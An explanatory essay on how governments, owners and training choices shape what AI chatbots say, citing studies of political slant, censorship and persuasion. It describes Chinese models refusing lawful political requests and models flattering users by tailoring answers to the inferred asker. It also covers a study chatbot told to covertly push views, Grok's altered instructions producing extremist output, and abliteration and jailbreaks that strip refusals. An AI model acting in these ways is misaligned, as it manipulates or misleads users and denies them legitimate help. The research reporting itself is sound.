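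The order covers only government purchases, and any customer may choose what to buy. A company that dislikes the conditions can give up the sale or make a separate version for federal agencies. The risk to the public is that a company might find it simpler to train one model that satisfies the government and sell it to everyone. Mitra and colleagues give no evidence that any provider has done this, so the order is better evidence of the administration's aims than of its effects.

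China's cybersecurity standards committee requires generative AI models that the public uses to avoid content that violates "core socialist values". The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to answer some questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwanese independence, and researchers have measured similar gaps in other Chinese models.

China shows that having many AI providers can do little against legal coercion. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba compete hard, but a Chinese user who switches between them stays under the same censorship rules. Their open weights help more, because someone abroad can retrain a copy to answer the forbidden questions. But anyone who offers that copy to the public inside China would still have to obey the rules.

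### Who controls the controller

An owner can slant a chatbot without bribing anyone. The owner mainly risks losing users and employees who find out, and users are less likely to find out because the chatbot answers them privately. Mitra and colleagues mention Grok, which repeated a conspiracy theory that its owner, Elon Musk, had helped to popularise. The usual safeguard is that a company has many owners who want different things, but AI companies don't always give owners votes in proportion to their shares.

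When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described an unusual arrangement that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

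Anthropic's governance arrangement closes some routes to capture. A billionaire or a foreign government can't take over the company by buying shares on the stock market, and a politician can't win over the trustees by raising the value of their shares, because they don't own any directly. Investors who would rather please the government than lose a contract can't outvote the founders.

But control rests with very few people. Besley and Prat expect companies with many owners to be the hardest to influence because a government can't easily find something that all the owners want. After the sale, Anthropic may have thousands of owners, but a government would mainly have to persuade or frighten seven founders and a few trustees. The founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which they can do without losing their vote. This reduces the temptation to put profit first,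 but it also means they would lose less money if a slanted model drove users away.

The trust's power has no end date, but the rules can be amended. And nobody in this arrangement represents the people who use Claude.

### Whether large firms can resist

Defenders of concentrated control can reply that a large company can better resist a government. A small one may not survive losing its main customer or fighting a long court case, and the financially weak newspapers that Trombetta and Rossignoli describe gave in to much less pressure.

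Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 suggests that a large provider can resist a government better than a small one. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", but the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged this in court and that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. A small start-up that lost the same customers might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

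Size helped much less in June. Anthropic turned down officials' informal requests on 12 June, but that evening, after receiving a legal order with criminal penalties, it switched off a model with hundreds of millions of users. The company publicly disagreed with the order, but the lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes came from a customer with employees in Canada. The customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court little time to decide whether they were lawful.

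A large company also has more to lose. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale earlier that month, and Kahn thought the order could make investors less enthusiastic. Even a few weeks without its newest product could damage the sale, so the government didn't have to threaten the company's survival. A university hosting an open-weight model has far fewer lawyers but no share sale to protect. If officials closed its service, another host with a copy could offer the same model.

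## How providers' choices change what AI systems say

A developer's choices can make a chatbot favor one side, even if nobody has bribed or threatened the developer. These choices include the training text, the rating instructions and the sources the chatbot searches. Outsiders can measure some of the effects by putting the same questions to many models.

### Slant by country and language

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from different countries by having them describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, without asking for the models' own opinions. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. Asking for descriptions is fairly close to ordinary use, since people who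 ask a chatbot about Edward Snowden usually just want to know who he is.

The maker's country made a clear difference. American models answering in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model's assessments of people also varied with the language of the question. Buyl and colleagues also found differences among American models, mostly over progressive values.

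None of this proves that anyone chose the slant. A model trained mostly on Chinese newspapers will pick up their judgements whatever its developer wants, and the effect of language suggests that the training text matters a lot. The method could also miss some slant, because a model that rates flattering portraits as neutral would rate its own the same way. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

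### Left and right in American politics

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, and collected 180,126 judgements of their political slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. People, especially Republicans, saw noticeably less slant when the models were given a short instruction to be neutral.

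In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put these questions to six newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and that a reporter noted whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model:

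| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. An owner evidently can't instill values in a model just by announcing them.

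The companies disputed the test. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic said people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The 30-word limit makes the test harsh, because a model that would normally write a paragraph for each side may have to choose. But Gemini fitted both sides in almost every time, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. A more serious problem is that the *Post* reached the models through paid connections and supplied its own system prompt. The results therefore apply to the models, and the chatbots most people use may behave somewhat differently.

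Similar results have come from outside the United States. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several models a Danish news site's candidate test for the 2022 general election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all favoured certain parties and were generally in the centre or to the left of it.

Closed models may have a stronger political lean than open ones. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open-weight models. The researchers also had models sort news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. A newspaper or social network that used such a model to label articles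 would pass the model's mistakes on even to readers who had never used a chatbot.

### Why a neutral answer is hard to define

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. An answer could count as neutral if it gave each side equal space, reflected what most people think, or kept to the evidence. These rules lead to different answers. Evidence may show whether executions deter murderers, but not whether a state is entitled to kill them. Majority opinion differs between countries, so a model that followed it would favour the death penalty in some and oppose it in others.

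Equal space is the easiest rule to check, but it can produce strange results. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its army to seize new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many scholars also think a middle position helps whichever side is already stronger. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflicted with scientific consensus, so a model could not have given them equal space without misleading people about the facts.

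Kuenzler and Schmid use the term "communication bias" for systematically favouring some perspectives over others, and note that the favoured claims may be neither true nor false. For example, a fact-checker could approve every sentence of an answer about immigration with four paragraphs on crime and one on work.

The slant also depends on who the model thinks is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave standard political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 answers. For 500 survey questions on which Americans divide most sharply by party, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans:

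| What the asker said | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing about politics | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the models' answers moved about eight times as far for the Republican asker as for the Democratic one. Part of that difference may be because the answers had little room left to move toward the Democrat. But Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an asker who had said nothing about politics wanted to hear. The models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time, and when asked to describe this person, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of the slant in earlier studies therefore probably came from models fitting their answers to the researchers questioning them.

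Tailoring answers to each user makes public oversight harder. If a chatbot tells a conservative that taxes are too high and a progressive that they are too low, its answers may look balanced on average, although neither user got a balanced answer or has much reason to complain. To detect this, an auditor would have to pose as users of many kinds, and even then would miss the effect of what the chatbot has learned about a real person over months of conversation.

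### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic report much less slant than the independent studies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, inflaming the user's feelings, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to discuss politics without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models. It did best on calm questions and worst on emotional ones, particularly those from the left.

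OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure understates how often its political answers are biased, because it also counts answers about subjects like recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1 percent. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got one answer a week, 0.01 percent would be 120,000 biased answers a week.

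Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) pairs requests from opposite political sides, such as essays defending the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies, and compares how much help a model gives with each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded answers to 1,350 pairs. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6.

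To its credit, Anthropic reported that two competitors scored higher than Claude, and it published the questions and grading instructions. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Using a model as the judge also matters, though less than one might fear. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of the answers, it agreed with Claude on about 92 percent of the pairs. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

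Anthropic's results and the *Post*'s don't really contradict each other. Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask for help, and the *Post* measured how a model answers when nobody has taken a side. A model that helps both sides equally may still favor one in its own answers. Grok 4 did very well in Anthropic's test, and seven months later its successor gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers to the *Post*. For the public, the *Post*'s measure probably matters more, because people who want to understand a policy are likely to ask about it without first taking a side.

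### Errors and sources

A model can be balanced and still get the news wrong. The largest test of accuracy is from October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. The BBC led the test, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages.

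They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Google's models looked the most balanced in the tests of slant, but its assistant, Gemini, did worst in this one. It had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

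Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act, so the journalists had some reason to mark strictly. But they used the same criteria for all four assistants, so strict marking can't easily explain why Gemini did much worse than the others.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report from May, describes a newer test in which Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and nearly 52 percent of Grok's did. Forum AI also announced that 90 percent of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this figure combines very different faults. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, and because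 it sells evaluations, it benefits when chatbots seem to need them.

Forum AI found that the chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, in 35 percent of answers about foreign policy. ChatGPT did so in 51 percent of its answers and Grok in 44 percent. RT is a reasonable source for what the Russian government claims, but a poor one for what happened in a Ukrainian town. A foreign government may therefore be able to influence chatbots' answers without gaining control of an American provider, by publishing many free articles that the provider's search tool will find.

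### Grok's changed instructions

Changing a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions it is given, can affect what it tells all its users at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling people on X, Musk's social network, about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated. The next day xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without permission, and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

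In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) treat the South African claims as part of a deliberate effort to promote Musk's politics. Musk had publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disliked on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon shifted. That July, after xAI told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll. xAI removed the instruction and later said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

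The public found out quickly because Grok replies to people on X, where everyone can read its answers. Thousands of users could compare the same strange remarks within hours, which they couldn't have done with private chats. Praise of Hitler was also easy to notice, whereas an instruction to leave out one minister's tax affairs could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The July episode also suggests that an owner can't steer a model very precisely with a line or two of text. Musk presumably wanted a chatbot that would offend progressives, but the result embarrassed his company. Still, Grok's answers seem to have shifted somewhat. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. In the *Post*'s test a year later, Grok gave more right-leaning answers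 than any other model, though most of its leaning answers were still to the left. On trans rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public views. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody intervened on certain topics. That is plausible, but a single topic is weak evidence, and Grok could have learned the same view from its training text.

### What Chinese models refuse

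Political censorship in Chinese models is easier to measure than slant, because a refusal is usually obvious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 percent of the requests set in China but only 24 percent of those set abroad. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't help with petitions in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. The models treated requests set in invented places about the same as those set abroad, so they were reacting to China and not to place names in general. American models showed a weaker version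 of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies.

The Chinese models most often refused requests to mobilise others, rejecting 60 percent of them, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They were also much more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people in support of the government than requests to praise it. Liu and colleagues connect this with earlier research on Chinese censors, who often let people criticise officials but quickly remove posts that could bring a crowd together.

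However, the models were cruder than those censors. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although three of the four correctly distinguished criticism from organising about 95 percent of the time when asked to. This may be because a developer risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by blocking a harmless one.

When asked in Chinese, the models evaded 23 percent of the political requests without openly refusing, for instance by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2 percent in English. A researcher who counted only outright refusals would underestimate how much the models withhold from Chinese speakers.

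### What outsiders can remove

Some of this censorship comes from filters that the provider runs alongside the model. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched a Chinese chatbot, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Filters like these are absent when someone else runs the model's weights.

Even a company that only wants help with accounts can run into refusals. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese models on questions about annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The eight models refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts, which is too rare to bother most businesses. But whether a model refused depended partly on which company's service handled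 the question, so two people using the same open-weight model through different services could get different answers without knowing why.

Other refusals come from training and stay in every copy until somebody removes them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions one method, abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. Retraining can also remove them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

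Removing a model's refusals doesn't restore information that the developer left out of its training data. If that data omitted a massacre, the model may invent an account of it. Subtle bias can also remain. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is well known and easy to test for, but a slightly too favourable account of a Chinese port in Africa could go unnoticed through repeated corrections.

These corrections also do nothing for people who use the developer's own app, as most do.

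Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that some Western models also give censored answers when people write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the Chinese text they were trained on had already passed through the government's controls.

### Do alignment methods help censors?

Ball and Hackemann use the Grok and Chinese cases to argue more broadly that alignment methods work equally well for any purpose. Alignment is the work of making AI models behave as people intend, and researchers usually see it as protection against harm. But the training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre.

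In one comparison of ways to control what a model says, removing a subject from the training data is the most expensive and the most thorough, while system prompts and output filters are cheap but leave the model's knowledge intact. China already uses methods of both kinds. Its internet regulator reportedly makes providers prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

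One answer is that censors don't need much help from alignment researchers. A government can ban foreign chatbots, as China has done. A list of forbidden words will block many answers, and in Grok's case a written instruction was enough. Ball and Hackemann accept that governments have other means of censorship, and they don't want alignment research to stop, because chatbots without safeguards have harmed people too. They ask for more openness about how companies train models, standard tests for suppressed information, and competition between providers.

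The warning about censorship is more persuasive about the future. Today's censorship is clumsy, and people notice when a chatbot refuses to discuss a mild complaint about the government. Better methods would let a censor block only the requests that matter and answer the rest normally, so most users would never suspect it. But the same precision would let an honest provider stop hackers without turning away the people trying to catch them. It seems impossible to develop one use without the other. A society can still influence who controls the methods and how easily outsiders can find out what they have been used for.

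Ball and Hackemann also discuss the idea that jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, serve as insurance for freedom, much as virtual private networks let people under authoritarian governments reach blocked websites. Jailbreaks are rather poor insurance, because a provider can fix one overnight.

### More providers, similar answers

Competition protects the public only if competing models give different answers, and in the tests of American politics they mostly didn't. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left until the user claimed to be a Republican. Five of the six that the *Post* tested also leaned left, including the two that their owners promote as alternatives to left-wing AI. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers. If a new company trains its model on an older model's output, the new model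 will inherit many of the older one's tendencies, whatever the company's owner believes.

An election study from Japan shows how this can happen even when models search for current information. Miyazaki and Hall invented voters with different backgrounds and opinions and asked five models which party each voter should support, collecting 36,300 recommendations. When the voter had left-leaning opinions, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held identical positions on those issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information available to the models. They repeated the study in March 2026 with the four most powerful models of the time and found the same patterns.

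The agreement is a little less striking than it sounds, because the five models came from only three companies. Two were versions of Grok and two were from OpenAI. But much of the market is similar, with many products built on a few companies' models.

Shared sources weaken the case for having many providers. Suppose each of five providers has a 30 percent chance of leaving out an important fact. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all five leave it out is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If their omissions all come from gaps in the same training text, the chance is still 30 percent, and adding five more providers wouldn't reduce it. The same applies to errors, so a user who checks one chatbot against another may find the same mistake in both.

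Models do differ, though. Gemini presented both sides of questions on which GPT-5.5 presented only one, and Chinese and American models disagree sharply about Chinese dissidents. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall sees two possible futures: healthy competition among AI models with different, well-informed political views, or a media system that billionaires control. The tests suggest a third, in which many companies sell models that express much the same opinions.

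Providers can easily make models' answers differ on the surface. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall changed how slanted people found a model's answers with one short instruction. It is harder to vary the information in those answers, because that requires different training texts and different sources to search, such as local newspapers, court records and books that the largest companies haven't licensed or translated. A provider that offered such sources might add more to what people can learn than ten more companies hosting Kimi.

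## How far AI answers change what people believe

How much a provider can sway public opinion with slanted answers depends on how many people get political information from its model and how far the answers change each person's beliefs. Surveys suggest that few people get news from chatbots so far. Experiments have measured very different effects on beliefs, mostly because some researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot and others waited for the subject to come up.

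### How many people get news from a chatbot

The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, surveys news habits around the world every year. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Only 1 percent called AI their main source. Use ranged from 17 percent in the youngest age group to 5 percent in the oldest.

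The use of chatbots for news varies about as much between countries as between generations. In South Korea 14 percent used them this way, compared with 4 percent in Britain, the lowest figure in the survey, according to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Use in the United States had hardly grown in a year, although most of the leading providers are American.

Most people who get news from chatbots also get plenty of it elsewhere. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18 percent used chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of those who look at the news once a day. People who use chatbots for news most often ask follow-up questions about a story, but a third also ask whether a news source is reliable, which gives the chatbot's provider some influence over how far they trust other sources.

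These figures understate AI's reach in some ways. They leave out the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and people who ask a chatbot whether a pension reform will leave them worse off may not think of the answer as news.

### One source or ten

Andrea Prat's measure of attention share gives a source less weight when its users also have other sources. It helps show why a chatbot's audience can be less important than it looks. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat compares Bob, who gets all his news from one source, with Alice, who uses the same source and nine others. If Alice divides her time equally among them, the source has 100 percent of Bob's attention and 10 percent of hers.

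Prat then links attention to votes with a deliberately simple assumption. Some share of voters, m, are naive, and each of them follows the advice of one of their sources, picked at random. If A is a source's attention share across the whole electorate, the largest share of votes it can swing is

m × A

If one voter in five is naive, the source could swing 20 votes among 100 people like Bob but only two among 100 people like Alice. Both groups would count equally in audience figures.

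The Reuters Institute's figures allow a rough estimate for chatbots. If the 1 percent of people who call AI their main source give it all their attention, and the other 9 percent who use it weekly give it a tenth of theirs, the attention share of all chatbots together is 1.9 percent. If one voter in five is naive, chatbots could swing about 0.4 percent of votes by all pushing the same way. For comparison, British regulators put the attention share of Rupert Murdoch's newspapers at about 3 percent in 2016.

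In Prat's 2017 data, older people, women, and poorer and less educated people tended to rely on fewer sources. Chatbots have so far spread fastest among young people and news enthusiasts, so their typical user is probably closer to Alice. That could change if people who never read a newspaper start asking chatbots about the news.

### What one conversation can do

Two large studies published in December 2025 found that a chatbot can change political opinions within a few minutes. In the first, conducted two months before the 2024 election, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of earlier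 campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opponents by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard a lot about Trump. About a third of the effect in the American study remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on deception.

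The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive. British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Giving the model personal information about the user, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

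The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than just telling it to persuade.

Accuracy fell as the number of factual claims rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people who disagreed by about 26 points, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

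The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims, though. The researchers also told a Llama model to make things up, and it produced more falsehoods without changing more minds. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Someone could therefore mislead the public effectively with accurate facts chosen from one side, which neither fact-checkers nor a filter for falsehoods would catch.

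### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The study recorded 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. In the first three of four experiments, the persuader argued for a British policy, and the researchers measured participants' agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and had three weeks' notice.

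| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but this made little difference. Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

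In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Whether people thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of the persuader's information was false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

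Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. It is impressive that a 14-minute conversation with the AI still had an effect after most of a year, but a campaign using this method to win votes would do best to start shortly before the election.

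### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a political conversation took place. A provider that wanted to secretly influence its users would have to wait for them to raise a suitable subject, or raise it without making them suspicious. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing this.

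They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, read files and talk aloud. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. Some brought along a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

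- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everybody whether or not they work.
- 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions told the model to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into talk about work and money.

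Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the secret group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the people in the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested questions to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end of the study.

Velez and colleagues found that, on a scale combining three opinion questions, the secret persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. They also treated one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. Secret persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for secret persuasion's effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect.

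The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the difference. After adjusting for people who never received the argument, Velez and colleagues still estimated an effect of just 0.068 standard deviations on those who did. People whose ordinary conversations offered more openings got more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their views didn't shift any further. The arguments were probably weak because they were made in passing. Sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per ordinary conversation, compared with 212 per open one.

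Timing exaggerates the contrast too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was strongest, but a secret remark about basic income might have been weeks old by the final survey. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the secret remarks had so little effect, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. If the open conversation's effect faded as the AI's did in the British experiments, about 3 points would have remained after several months.

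People in the secret group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost. The evidence is fairly weak, because people in the secret group actually used the chatbot about as much as everyone else. But a provider that tried harder to persuade people would be easier to catch, and people who notice a bias may stop listening. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), an experiment on economic misconceptions, found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased.

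In a smaller test during the project's first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable view and the other half a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the secret remarks on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This test deserves as much attention as the main one because it is closer to what happens when a user asks a slanted chatbot about a policy. The user has chosen the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to bring it up.

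Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At those rates, someone who had ten conversations a week would have four or five about politics over eight weeks, but probably none about elections or voting.

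### What a one-point shift is worth

A provider's secret campaign would shift a referendum by roughly its reach among voters multiplied by its effect on those it reaches. The table assumes 100 million voters and an effect of 1 percentage point on those reached. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

| Share of voters who use the chatbot | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
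|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.2 points |
| 35% | 350,000 | 0.7 points |
| 100% | 1 million | 2 points |

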